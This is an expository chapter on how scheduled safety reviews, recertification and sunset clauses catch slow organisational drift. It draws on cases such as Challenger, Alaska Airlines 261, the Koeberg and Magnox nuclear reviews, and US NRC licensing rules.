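# Scheduled safety reviews, recertification and sunset clauses as checks on slow drift

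## Slow drift and the case for reviewing on a fixed date

A scheduled safety review is a full examination of an installation, an organisation, a professional's competence or a law, due on a date set in advance whether or not anything has gone wrong. Nuclear regulators in many countries ask for one at every power plant about every ten years. Medical boards put expiry dates on specialists' certificates, and legislatures do the same for some statutes and agency charters. These arrangements address a weakness of everyday oversight, in which managers and inspectors respond to accidents, complaints and alarms. A change slow enough to cause none of these can go a long way before anyone looks at it.

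Drift here means a series of changes, each too small to raise an alarm, that together move a system away from the condition in which someone judged it acceptable. The changes can be decisions, such as allowing a slightly longer gap between inspections, or wear in a machine. They can also happen in the system's surroundings while the system itself stays the same.

Suppose a hospital has one emergency generator. When inspectors approve it, the generator can deliver 1,000 kilowatts, and the equipment that must keep running in a power cut draws 700, leaving a margin of 300. Hospital rules require an engineer to assess any new load above 25 kilowatts. Twice a year, a department installs equipment that draws 20 kilowatts, and the aging generator loses 10 kilowatts of output a year. The margin therefore shrinks by 50 kilowatts a year and is gone after six years. Nobody has broken a rule, because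 all twelve purchases were under the threshold. The generator has also passed every monthly test, but technicians only start the engine and let it idle. The staff will discover the problem only when the mains fail and one more machine overloads the generator.

### Why organisations drift

Small changes don't always accumulate. If some departments retired equipment while others bought it, the hospital's margin would rise and fall without shrinking overall. Several researchers have tried to explain why small changes in working organisations so often go in the same direction.

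In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) compared people at work to the molecules of a gas. They constantly vary how they do their jobs, within three limits: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and the boundary of safe operation. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to save effort, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. Backup defences hide this movement, because in a plant with several layers of protection, a breach of one has no visible effect and nobody learns from it. Under cost pressure, all the layers tend to decay together. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions on ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbour and timetable had each saved somebody time or money, and none of the people who made them could see the whole. On this view, the final slip matters little, because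 another would have caused the same accident later.

The official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 led the sociologist Diane Vaughan to think that calculating managers had ignored the rules, as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the archives, she found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. The trouble lay in the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets, which engineers had expected to survive each flight undamaged. In 1981 they found damage, investigated it, and judged it acceptable. The next flight had none, which seemed to confirm that they had fixed the problem. Later tests persuaded them that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and over the years they accepted more and more damage. Each decision looked routine at the time, Vaughan (2024) writes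 in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, but together they had "a cumulative directionality that was stunning". She calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people reinterpret evidence that a system is not behaving as designed until they no longer regard it as a deviation.

Everyone at the agency knew the history of the damage. In *System Effects*, a chapter comparing Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan argues that the pattern in which the information arrived kept it from causing alarm. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one without. Sometimes the damage exceeded the accepted range, but in circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect them again. At other times it recurred so often that it came to look normal. The first acceptance then served as a precedent, and newcomers who questioned it learned that this was how the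 work was done.

The phrase "drift into failure" comes from Sidney Dekker, an aviation safety researcher. *Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) lists five features of this drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, technology that is harder to control than it looks, and contributions from the bodies meant to contain risk. Uneven information helps drive the process. A manager who lengthens a maintenance interval sees the saving at once but has no comparable figure for the safety lost.

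The best-documented example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 and killed all 88 people on board. A long screw and a nut moved the horizontal tail to control the aircraft's pitch, and the nut's threads had worn away. Greasing slows that wear, and measuring the play between nut and screw reveals it. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how the intervals for both tasks grew.

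| Date | Flight hours between lubrications | Flight hours between wear measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice, 1960s | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | unchanged |
| 1988 | unchanged | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | unchanged |
| 1994 | 1,600 | unchanged |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Some of these steps were not small, and the last one lengthened the lubrication interval by more than half. They raised no alarm because each added to a figure that committees of airlines, manufacturers and regulators had already accepted, and because several resulted indirectly when the airline rearranged the larger maintenance checks that included lubrication.

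The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the aviation regulator, instead identifies the probable cause as the airline's insufficient lubrication of the part. It lists the longer intervals, and the regulator's approval of them, as contributing factors, along with a design that had no safeguard against complete loss of the threads. Drift therefore doesn't fully explain the accident, since there was also an ordinary lapse in maintenance. But the two accounts are compatible. When the interval is short, one missed greasing does limited harm and somebody soon measures the wear. By 1996 the longer intervals had removed most of that safety margin.

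Rasmussen, Vaughan and Dekker all describe organisations that drift through their own actions. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) covers whole societies, and threats such as antibiotic resistance that no single organisation controls. It defines a "creeping crisis" as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, gives advance signs through smaller events, attracts varying attention, and gets an incomplete response from the authorities. The size of the threat and the attention it gets can change independently. Dealing competently with a symptom may even make matters worse, because attention falls while the cause remains.

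This literature calls for caution because most of these studies start from a disaster and work backwards, and almost any accident follows a series of earlier relaxations. Organisations that relaxed their rules just as much and came to no harm are seldom the subject of case studies. Some relaxation is also reasonable. Before 1985, for example, Alaska Airlines measured wear every 2,500 hours, well inside the manufacturer's 3,600, and grounded aircraft more often than the advice required. A list of small changes therefore proves little until someone adds them up and compares the result with a standard.

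### Event triggers and calendar triggers

An event trigger starts a review when something happens, such as an accident or a measurement crossing a limit. A calendar trigger starts one on a set date, regardless of what has happened. Industries with serious hazards use both. According to a 2025 draft safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), routine reviews of operation and special reviews after major events are the primary means of keeping nuclear plants safe, and some states have added a periodic reassessment to capture the cumulative effects of ageing and modification.

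Event triggers can miss drift because the definition of an event changes along with practice. Dekker points out that before 1985, an Alaska Airlines mechanic who found that a 2,500-hour wear check had not taken place could have reported an incident. By 1996, a gap nearly four times as long was the approved schedule. Mechanics also did not report that they greased the part at night, from the basket of a lift truck, through openings that barely admitted a hand, because this was a normal part of the job. Dekker concludes that in very safe industries, normal work rather than a run of incidents precedes an accident, and doubts that more incident reporting would help much.

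The shuttle fits that conclusion less well. NASA's engineers found O-ring damage after many flights, recorded it and analysed it. But they dealt with it one flight at a time, and started each analysis from the previous decision to accept the damage. An event trigger can thus fail because nothing registers as an event, or because many events do and nobody assesses them together.

A better event trigger would solve some of these cases. If the hospital's rule had called for an inquiry whenever the total margin fell below 100 kilowatts, engineers would have started one early in the fifth year. But such a trigger works only if somebody knows beforehand which quantity matters, keeps measuring it, and acts when it reaches the limit. Alaska Airlines had a limit, but the rules did not make clear what to do when a reading equalled it. In 1997 technicians measured the play in the accident aircraft at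 0.040 inch, exactly the maximum. A later measurement gave a lower figure, and the aircraft went back into service with the old part. The rules did not require technicians to keep the readings, so nobody could check them for a trend.

A review on a fixed date goes ahead even if nobody has noticed a problem. Nobody has to persuade busy managers that a faint suspicion deserves an expensive inquiry, or imply that a colleague has been careless. Boin and colleagues observe that a creeping crisis develops slowly enough to give authorities time to act, but that the time is useless if they do not realise they need it. A scheduled review gives them an occasion to look even when attention is low.

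A fixed review date also makes people look again after the lessons of an accident have faded. After Challenger, NASA strengthened its safety staff and its tracking of anomalies. Budget cuts then reduced the staff again, successful missions made the cuts seem justified, and engineers came to treat insulating foam striking the shuttle as a maintenance matter. In 2003 one such strike destroyed Columbia. Vaughan records that the Columbia board found the causes of the Challenger accident still in place. An accident inquiry ends with its report, so if its remedies decay, people may not find out until another accident unless someone has already set a date to check.

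A fixed date is not enough, as the same two cases show. At Alaska Airlines, the greasing and wear measurements were scheduled tasks, but the schedule itself slipped. NASA held a Flight Readiness Review before every launch, whether or not anyone had raised a concern. The review had four levels and an adversarial format, and about 150 people attended the final level. Yet the reviewers ratified the decision to fly with damaged seals, because the senior participants depended on the project engineers for their evidence. An outside safety panel was independent, but it inspected too rarely to make up for the internal reviewers' lack of independence.

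Dekker would object that committees, approvals and guidance can make an organisation harder to understand, and that another layer of review might make this worse. Rasmussen wanted people to be able to see the limits of safe operation as they worked, which a review every ten years cannot make possible. These are objections to relying on scheduled reviews alone and to conducting them badly. Evidence is still needed to establish whether a well-designed review finds problems that daily oversight misses.

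### Three families of scheduled review

The most elaborate kind is the periodic safety review (PSR) of nuclear power plants. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes it as a full reassessment of a plant's safety, which operators usually repeat once a decade, and divides the work into 14 areas called safety factors. A plant that started up in 2000 and followed that schedule would have been reviewed around 2010 and 2020, and its next review would be due around 2030, even if it had never had a notable fault. Operators and regulators may also use the results when deciding whether to renew a licence or restart a plant after a long shutdown.

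Recertification means renewing a time-limited certificate held by a person, an organisation or a product after a new check. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies US specialists in adult medicine, stopped issuing lifetime certificates to new candidates in 1990. Doctors certified under the new rule had to pass another examination within ten years or lose their certified status, however good their record.

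A sunset clause ends a law, an agency or a permission on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in September 2004 because Congress did not extend it. Many US states have applied sunset clauses to their own agencies. A sunset clause forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but it need not require them to study how the law has worked.

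### What a review consists of, and how to judge it

Any such review has six parts, which the hospital generator can illustrate. The steps are listing the equipment, measuring the load, and combining the two into a judgment of the whole. The reference standard is what the reviewers compare the present state with. In the fifth year, the margin is only 50 kilowatts smaller than the year before but 250 smaller than at the original approval, and a modern code might require more than the original 300. Depth is how thoroughly the reviewers check the generator. They could read the monthly test log, which contains only passes, or run the generator at full load for an hour. The reviewers may be the technicians who keep that log or engineers from elsewhere.

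The interval matters too. A review in year five finds 50 kilowatts left, while one in year ten comes four years too late. The default outcome is what happens if nobody carries out the review or no decision follows it. Either the hospital goes on operating as before, or its permission to operate lapses.

The test for every example in the following chapters is whether the reviewers found cumulative change that routine oversight had missed. A review does not pass by producing a long report, listing improvements or rediscovering a fault that maintenance staff were already tracking. A review that finds no drift is harder to interpret, because there may have been none or the reviewers may not have looked closely enough. Later events sometimes settle the question, as they did at Oroville Dam in California, where a spillway broke up in 2017 after decades of inspections.

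## How a nuclear periodic safety review is carried out

In a periodic safety review, the operator of a nuclear plant examines the plant, and the regulator then examines the operator's work. The IAEA described the procedure in its 2013 guide, SSG-25. Its 2025 draft, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (DS535), is meant to replace that guide. *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)*, a list of pending standards from the German reactor safety organisation GRS, puts the draft at step 8, when member states comment, and the IAEA does not appear to have published it since.

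Both texts divide the work into four phases. The operator and the regulator agree on the terms, the operator reviews the plant, the regulator assesses that review, and the two agree on a plan of improvements with dates. The whole process should take no more than three years, and usually less after the first review.

A hypothetical plant can illustrate where reviewers should notice a slow change. It has a tank of 1,000 cubic metres of water, which must cool the reactor for 24 hours after an emergency shutdown if other supplies fail. The original safety analysis assumed a full tank and a need for 800 cubic metres, leaving 200 to spare. Over ten years, engineers make eight modifications that also draw on the tank, such as a larger cooler for a room of electrical switches. Each uses 15 cubic metres over the 24 hours. Plant rules require a new calculation for the whole tank only when a single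 modification uses more than 20 cubic metres, so each time the engineers check only the new equipment.

### The basis document

Before the examination starts, the operator writes a "basis document" and seeks the regulator's agreement to it. The document lists the subjects to cover, the codes and standards to use as the reference (which vary by country), the method for ranking findings, and a timetable. It also sets a cut-off date. Reviewers disregard standards and information that appear after that date, so that all the teams work from the same information about the plant.

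The wording of the basis document can affect whether reviewers find a slow change. For some subjects, the IAEA draft allows a "programmatic" review, in which the team checks that a process is sound without examining everything it has produced. If the basis document allowed this for modifications, the reviewers of the invented plant would find eight complete and properly signed files, and nobody would add up the water. Any total would also leave out a ninth modification made a month after the cut-off date.

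The reviewers also need to know what the designers originally required. In the first review of an older plant, they may find drawings that don't match the equipment, or gaps in the record of what each system had to do. The operator should reconstruct that record at or near the start of the review. Without the figure of 800 cubic metres, nobody can work out how much margin the plant has lost.

### The 14 safety factors

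The safety factors fall into five groups. Operators may divide the work differently, provided that they still cover everything.

| Group | Safety factor | What the reviewers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | 1. Plant design | Does the design, with all its modifications, meet the licence and current standards? |
| | 2. Actual condition of structures, systems and components | What state is the equipment in, and will it last until the next review? |
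| | 3. Equipment qualification | Is there proof that equipment will work in the conditions it may have to face? |
| | 4. Ageing | Does the operator understand and control the ways in which equipment deteriorates? |
| Safety analysis | 5. Deterministic safety analysis | Do the calculations for specified accidents still fit the plant? |
| | 6. Probabilistic safety assessment | Do the estimates of how likely accidents are still fit the plant? |
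| | 7. Hazard analysis | Is the protection against fires, floods, earthquakes and other hazards still adequate? |
| Performance and experience | 8. Safety performance | Do the plant's own records and indicators point to a problem? |
| | 9. Feedback of operating experience | Does the operator learn from other plants and from research? |
| Management | 10. Organization, the management system and safety culture | Can the organisation keep running the plant safely? |
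| | 11. Operational limits and conditions and operating procedures | Are the limits and procedures adequate, and do staff keep to them? |
| | 12. Human factors | Are there enough qualified staff, and do working arrangements help them avoid mistakes? |
| | 13. Emergency planning | Are plans, people and equipment ready, on the site and outside it? |
| Environment | 14. Radiological impact on the environment | Does the operator monitor its discharges properly and keep them low? |

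Several teams work in parallel and record their findings as strengths or deviations. A strength is a practice that matches or exceeds current good practice. A deviation is a failure to meet current standards, the plant's own documents, or its licensing basis, which is the set of requirements and commitments on which its licence rests.

Not every deviation leads to a change. If the operator can find no reasonably practicable remedy, it must record the reasons and return to the problem later. It may also argue that a remedy is unnecessary, record why and close the matter, subject to the regulator's agreement where national rules require it. The remaining deviations go forward for improvement.

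Reviewers first consider cumulative change under plant design. Where a plant has had many modifications, the IAEA draft calls for examining their combined effects, such as the total load on electrical supplies and the demand for cooling water after a shutdown. At the invented plant, the design team does this and finds that the eight modifications have used 120 of the 200 cubic metres to spare in the tank. Three other teams also encounter the tank in their reviews.

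| Team | What it finds | Loss of margin (cubic metres) | Margin left if nothing else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant design | Eight modifications draw on the tank | 120 | 80 |
| Actual condition | Sediment has made part of the tank unusable | 30 | 170 |
| Hazard analysis | Hotter summers warm the water, so cooling takes more of it | 40 | 160 |
| Operating procedures | Staff may let the level fall to 97 per cent | 30 | 170 |
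| All four | | 220 | −20 |

Each team sees a comfortable margin and records a minor deviation. But taken together, the four changes leave the tank 20 cubic metres short.

### The global assessment

Someone should notice this during the global assessment, which begins once the teams have finished reviewing all 14 factors. Its purpose is to judge whether the plant as a whole is fit to keep operating. The IAEA draft calls for a team with experience of operation, design and safety that includes both people who worked on the factor reviews and people who did not.

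The team compares the findings with general safety principles. It also checks whether the plant still rules out, for practical purposes, accidents that would release radioactivity early or in large amounts, since that claim rests on both design and safety analysis. Finally, it examines defence in depth, the plant's successive, independent layers of protection. A few small deviations may look more serious if they all weaken the same layer.

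The team must also decide whether deviations that are acceptable individually are acceptable together. The draft discusses this in two paragraphs but gives no method. At the invented plant, the four losses are easy to add because all are measured in cubic metres of water. In practice, a team may have to combine a corroded pipe, an out-of-date procedure and a shortage of experienced staff, which have no common unit.

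Someone also has to notice connections between the findings. An appendix to the draft contains a matrix of the interfaces between factors, showing which teams are likely to need each other's results. The plant design team may need input from 12 of the other 13 factors, and the team on limits and procedures from all 13. Teams should pass on relevant findings immediately rather than wait for the global assessment. This helps, but the matrix only links whole subjects. The hazard team can see from it that they should talk to the design team, but someone still has to bring up specific details such as the tank.

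A strength can offset a deviation, temporarily or permanently. The draft's example is a plant that lacks automatic protection against a slow and very unlikely fault, but has operators with good procedures for handling it. This is sensible when the operators have time to act. However, this approach uses one layer of protection to compensate for a weakness in another, and Rasmussen's work on layers that decay together is a reason to check at the next review that the procedures and training are still as good.

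In *KNPS 3rd Periodic Safety Review Global Assessment and Integrated Implementation Plan Report*, Saban (2023) describes a global assessment at Koeberg, a South African plant that its owner, Eskom, wanted to run beyond its planned life. The factor teams had carried out 1,149 checks between 2019 and 2021 and recorded 14 strengths and 113 deviations. They graded one deviation high, 13 medium and 79 low, and considered the other 20 negligible.

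The assessment team compared the deviations and found 58 interactions, in many of which one deviation amplified another. It then grouped them by cause, layer of defence affected, and safety principle involved. This produced eight "global issues", underlying problems that can cause deviations in several factors. They included gaps in skilled staff and a failure to plan for funding shortages.

One of the eight is directly about drift. When the team sorted the deviations by safety principle, it saw that some design problems were old and well known, and that the plant had been slow to act on lessons from experience. Examples were the possible blockage of certain valves and the analysis of hydrogen hazards. The team concluded that Koeberg had a culture of tolerating long-standing deficiencies. None of the separate reviews had reached this conclusion. The reviewers of organisation and safety culture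 had recorded one low-grade deviation, and the reviewers of safety performance and of operating experience had recorded none. Staff already knew about the individual problems, much as NASA's engineers knew about the damaged O-rings, but the pattern became clear only when the team looked at them together.

The assessment had less effect on the grades. During the work on defence in depth, the team recommended regrading eight deviations, but a later step in the same assessment upheld none of these recommendations. Saban explains that the combined analysis produced no new information that would significantly change the severity of any deviation. Many of the eight were also linked to a global issue, which generally raised the priority of their remedies anyway. The explanation is fair, but it means the assessors found 58 interactions and still rated no deviation as more serious than before. They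 judged the plant safe to operate even without the improvements. Much of the total was due more to ten years of rising international standards, especially for severe accidents and external hazards, than to wear in the plant.

### Ranking, the plan and the regulator's decision

The operator ranks deviations by their significance for safety. The basic safety functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the fuel and confining radioactive material. If a deviation affects one of these, the IAEA draft bases its ranking on how often the resulting accidents might happen and how much harm they would do. Problems of management or paperwork need other criteria. Under the draft, the ranking should not rest on a numerical estimate of risk alone.

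Unlike a failure to match newer standards, a breach of the licensing basis calls for corrective action straight away, even if the review is unfinished. The invented plant is in breach because its licence relies on 24 hours of cooling, which the tank can't provide. The operator can order staff to keep the tank completely full, which recovers 30 cubic metres and turns a shortfall of 20 into a margin of 10. That makes the plant compliant again, but only just, and a bigger tank would then go into the long-term plan.

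This integrated implementation plan lists the improvements, their dates, and the people and money they need. It has to account for how the improvements affect each other, because each one is also a modification to the plant. If the fire protection team at the invented plant proposed new sprinklers fed from the same tank, the sprinklers would use up the margin that the operator had just recovered.

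At Koeberg, the factor teams made 165 proposals, which were merged and screened into a plan of 93 improvements, many of them further studies or changes to procedures. Twelve were in the most urgent category, 14 in the middle one and 67 in the lowest. The urgent ones were due by June 2027 or by dates in the application for longer operation. The rest could take until the next review begins in 2029, which is generous given that the assessors had just criticised the plant for leaving old deficiencies uncorrected.

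The regulator then examines the operator's reports. It may repeat calculations with different computer codes, raise issues that the operator missed, and ask for more improvements or earlier dates. At the invented plant, inspectors might well object to a margin of 10 cubic metres and demand a temporary second supply until the new tank is ready. Once the two sides agree on a revised plan, the regulator takes whatever licensing action national law provides for. Under the draft, operations that pose an unacceptable risk should stop until the operator has dealt with it. Eskom revised the Koeberg assessment twice in response to comments from the South African regulator.

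The review formally ends when the improvement plan is final. The operator makes the improvements afterwards, and must report significant delays and should finish most of the work well before the next review. A review can therefore be complete, and successful by its own criteria, while every problem it identified remains unfixed.

### The British Magnox reviews

Britain ran an early and large programme of such reviews. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate's *Report by HM NII on the results of Magnox LTSRs and PSRs*, published in 2000, covers more than a decade of them. The Magnox reactors, named after the magnesium alloy cans that hold their uranium fuel, were at 11 stations that started up between 1956 and 1971. Their owners had planned to run them for at least 20 to 25 years. In the late 1970s the owners told the inspectorate that they wanted to run them for longer, and the inspectorate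 made its agreement conditional on a "long term safety review" of each station.

Requests from operators prompted the first reviews. In 1990, however, the inspectorate gave every nuclear site a standard set of licence conditions, one of which required regular reassessment. The inspectorate and the operators agreed to carry this out every ten years.

The long term reviews had three objectives, which a government advisory committee endorsed in 1984. The operator had to confirm that the plant was safe enough to continue operating, identify anything that might limit its safe life, and compare the plant with modern standards and make any reasonably practicable improvements. An old reactor could fall short of a modern standard if the operator showed that closing the gap was not reasonably practicable.

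The first two stations under review, Berkeley and Bradwell, had problems that the inspectors expected to find at most other stations. The inspectors listed 12 "generic issues": the reactor pressure circuit, the concrete shield around it, shutdown systems, cooling after a shutdown, fire, earthquakes, the role of operating staff after a fault, the control room, ageing, refuelling machines, cranes and radiation protection. In 1988 the operators agreed to work on these at every station without waiting for its own review. By 1994 they had spent about £100 million. They strengthened the safety case for the pressure circuits, added separate means of shutting down and cooling the reactors, and built emergency centres where staff could read the instruments if they had to abandon the control room.

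Most of this was a response to progress in engineering. The demand for a second way of shutting down a reactor, independent of the control rods, had nothing to do with wear. Deterioration was the main concern in the ageing issue and in parts of the work on the pressure circuit, where operators had to show that old defects could not grow large enough to cause a failure and that the metal would stay sound for the rest of the station's life.

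The second round, the periodic safety reviews proper, followed between 1992 and 1998. It led to fewer equipment changes because the operators had recently compared their plants with modern standards. The inspectors mostly asked for better analysis. The table covers the stations that were still generating or had only just stopped when the inspectorate reported. "Open" means the inspectorate had not yet cleared a requirement.

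| Station | First review: year and requirements for further work | Second review: year and requirements | Results by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradwell | 1987: 17 | 1992: 48 | Separate shutdown system and extra emergency water supply; none open |
| Calder Hall and Chapelcross | 1990: 19, on top of 65 earlier recommendations | 1996: 35 | Additional automatic trips, fire protection, earthquake strengthening; 2 open |
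| Hinkley Point A | 1991: 49 | 1995: 20 | Better electrical supplies and fire protection; 1 open; both reactors shut |
| Dungeness A | 1994: 43 | 1996: 21 | New instruments and better electrical supplies; 2 open |
| Sizewell A | 1995: 45 | 1996: 30 | Repairs to boiler welds, protection against hot gas; 2 open |
| Oldbury | 1995: 32 | 1998: 19 | New control rods and better boiler water supply; 7 open |
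| Wylfa | 1995: 30 | due 2004 | New control rods, stronger electrical system; 3 open |

The counts mix major and minor items, so they reflect the inspectors' workload better than the level of danger. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate was also reporting on its own programme, which it called a success, and it gave no overall estimate of how much the risk fell.

Follow-up work was slow. Earthquake resistance, one of the generic issues the operators took on in 1988, was still unresolved at several stations in 2000, and work at Wylfa was likely to run into 2003. Some of the delay arose because the inspectorate wanted the stations to use better methods of analysis. In the wider programme, urgent operational work sometimes delayed the reviews, and both the operators and the inspectorate were short of specialists. The inspectorate maintained that its routine inspections had kept the stations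 safe in the meantime. For future reviews it proposed a much stricter timetable than Koeberg's, with operators completing significant improvements before its decision date and most other work within two years after it.

### What the reviews closed and what they found

Six Magnox reactors, two each at Berkeley, Hunterston A and Trawsfynydd, shut down between 1988 and 1993. In its report, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate gives economic reasons for each station's closure, although it writes near the start that their continued operation "could not be justified", which reads as if the reviews had closed them.

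At Berkeley, the review called for equipment changes and some difficult inspections, and the inspectorate wanted a satisfactory programme for them by March 1989. The operator closed the station on the last day of that month, for reasons the inspectorate describes as "economic, not safety". Hunterston A did well in its review, and the inspectors found nothing that would have prevented operation until 1994. To run beyond March 1990, however, it had to resolve all their key requirements, and its owner chose to close it by then. The reviews probably influenced both decisions by adding to the cost of staying open, but the inspectorate does not say how much they added or whether the stations would have been profitable without that cost.

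The case for crediting the review is stronger at Trawsfynydd. Neutrons from the core make the steel of a reactor vessel brittle over time, and the vessels there had received more than twice the dose of any other steel Magnox vessel. The inspectorate would accept the review only if the operator produced a better safety case for them. The reactors had been shut since February 1991 while the operator tried to produce one, and in July 1993 it gave up because maintaining an adequate safety margin would cost too much. Gradual deterioration led to this closure, and the review put the burden of proof on the operator. This does not show that the reviewers discovered the embrittlement, and the inspectorate does not claim that they did.

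Sizewell A provides better evidence that a periodic review can find defects. Both reactors shut down in December 1995 for inspections connected with the review, and the inspections found defects in the welds of three boiler shells on Reactor 2. That reactor stayed shut until March 1999 while the operator repaired them. Magnox reactors already had compulsory inspections every two to three years, so the review evidently prompted a search that the routine programme had not made. The inspectorate does not record whether the defects had grown in service or dated from the boilers' construction, in which case the review found a hidden fault rather than drift.

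Hinkley Point A is the least reassuring case. Inspectors had worried about the weld metal in its reactor vessels since the first review in 1991, when they cleared the station only until the end of that year. They accepted further evidence, and in April 1995 reported a satisfactory outcome to the second review. In December 1999, about halfway to the next ten-yearly review, new uncertainties about the vessel material undermined the safety case, and both reactors stayed shut. The operator submitted a revised case, the inspectors asked for more assurance, and in May 2000 the operator decided that the station was not worth the expense.

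## Judging by today's standards or by the original licence

How much drift reviewers find depends on whether they compare a plant with its condition at the last review, its original approval, or the standard a new plant would have to meet today.

Suppose a reactor starts up with 200 cubic metres of spare emergency cooling water, and small modifications use up 60 every ten years. After 30 years, only 20 are left. Meanwhile, accidents elsewhere have led the regulator to ask for a reserve of 250 at new plants.

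| Reference standard | What reviewers compare (cubic metres) | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Last review | 20 now, 80 ten years ago | 60 lost, the same as in each earlier decade |
| Original approval | 20 now, 200 at the start | 180 lost |
| Today's standard | 20 now, 250 for a new plant | 230 short |

Reviewers who compare a plant only with its last review see a loss as large as the one their predecessors accepted, and may well accept it too. Comparing it with the original approval reveals the whole loss. Comparing it with today's standard also shows that expectations have risen, but combines two problems in one figure. Changes at the plant account for 180 of the missing cubic metres, which suggests that the operator controls modifications badly, while the other 50 are required by today's standard but were never part of the plant. Reviewers can separate the two amounts only if they also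 know the original margin.

A newer standard can also be more lenient. *Periodic Safety Review*, a paper that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote for visiting experts in 2010, describes an example. A reactor vessel that neutrons have made brittle could crack if its inner surface cooled suddenly under pressure. The NRC concluded that the 20-year-old analyses behind its rule on this danger were too cautious, and it let operators use a more realistic method. Under that method, US vessels would not become brittle enough to be at risk until well after 40 years of operation. The calculated safety margin had grown even though the steel had not improved. That is reasonable if the new calculations are right, but reviewers who used only the new method could not tell how far the steel had deteriorated since the plant opened.

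### Current standards, where reasonably practicable

In the Magnox reviews, British inspectors compared old reactors with modern standards and asked for whatever improvements were "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had interpreted that phrase in Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner's death. It held that an employer must take a safety measure unless the employer can prove that the cost and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure would remove.

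The IAEA's 2025 draft guide similarly calls for reasonably practicable improvements where a plant falls short of current standards. "Current" means the latest revision of the standards that apply to the plant, but the draft says reviewers should also take account of national rules and the licensing basis agreed by the operator and regulator. Identical reactors in different countries may therefore be judged against different current standards.

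The main argument for judging by today's standards is that a plant can become inadequate without changing. If engineers built a sea wall to withstand a five-metre flood and newer studies predict six metres, the wall will still pass a review against the original licence.

The weakness is that what counts as "reasonably practicable" depends on how long the plant will run. An operator planning to close a plant in five years can fairly argue that an expensive improvement would bring too little benefit in the time left. If it then keeps extending the plant's life by five years, it can make the same argument each time and never carry out the work. Regulators can prevent this by assessing the improvement over the whole period the plant might run.

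### How the United States chose a different system

In the mid-1970s the NRC recognised that differences between older US plants and the standards it had adopted since licensing them might be important for safety. In 1977 it began the Systematic Evaluation Program to compare those plants with current standards. In 1984 its staff presented 27 lessons from the program and proposed a successor, which the NRC ran as a pilot. The NRC later moved many of the issues to a programme for problems that affect many plants, where work on them continued but no longer as part of an examination of one plant as a whole.

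The question came up again in the early 1990s, when the NRC was writing its rules for licence renewal. US law limits a reactor's first licence to 40 years, a term Congress chose for economic and antitrust reasons. The NRC can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. The agency considered a comprehensive review that would bring each plant closer to current standards. The NRC explained in the 2010 paper that it decided against this partly because it believed its inspectors and existing programmes already gave the public adequate protection.

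The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) explains the reasoning behind the 1995 renewal rule. The NRC should deal with a current safety weakness right away, not wait for the operator to apply for a renewal. The renewal review therefore covers only matters specific to the additional years. The safety matters are mainly the ageing of long-lived parts that don't move, such as reactor vessels and pipes. The NRC relies on routine maintenance rules for pumps and other moving parts because their wear is easier to detect.

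This is a good argument against leaving known problems until a fixed date. It is less persuasive for problems nobody has noticed, because it depends on daily oversight finding them.

A plant with a renewed licence must keep to its "current licensing basis", which changes whenever the NRC imposes a new requirement or the operator makes a permitted modification. This basis is neither the original approval nor today's standard for a new plant. An operator can modify a plant without asking the NRC first if, among other conditions, the change would cause no more than a "minimal" increase in the likelihood or consequences of the accidents and malfunctions in the plant's safety report. The operator then updates the report, and the next change is judged against the updated version. A long series of minimal increases could therefore add up, like the hospital's purchases of equipment.

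The rules partly protect against this. The operator needs approval for any change, however small, that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. At least every two years, it must also report the modifications it has made on its own authority, and inspectors check a sample of them.

### The backfit rule

A backfit is a change to an existing plant, or to the procedures or organisation that run it, that results from a new requirement or a new official interpretation of an old one. The NRC's backfit rule dates from 1970, and the agency revised it substantially in 1985 and 1988. The NRC can require a change regardless of cost if it is necessary to make a plant comply with existing rules or to give the public adequate protection, and the agency may also redefine what counts as adequate. For any other backfit, it must show that the change would substantially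 increase overall protection and that the benefit justifies the direct and indirect costs. A committee of senior managers examines the proposals. The rule is meant to keep requirements predictable for operators and to stop the NRC from spending its own resources and theirs on minor gains.

Both the British and the American tests take cost into account, but they can give different results. An improvement that costs 15 million dollars and brings safety benefits worth 10 million would fail the American test, because the costs exceed the benefits. In Britain the operator would have to make the improvement unless it could show that the costs were grossly disproportionate to the benefits, and a ratio of 1.5 to 1 would probably not be enough.

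The two systems also differ in who has to raise a shortfall first. In a periodic safety review, the operator has to list every way its plant falls short of current standards and respond to each. Under the backfit rule, an operator does not have to explain why its plant lacks a modern safety feature until NRC staff make a case for adding it.

Many of the major American upgrades followed accidents or attacks. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire protection rules in 1981. In 1983 a reactor at Salem twice failed to shut down automatically, and the NRC later required additional, independent equipment for such an emergency. It ordered security improvements after the attacks of September 2001, and new preparations for extreme natural events a year after the Fukushima accident of 2011. That last order applied to every US plant, and it reached most of them much sooner than a ten-yearly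 review would have.

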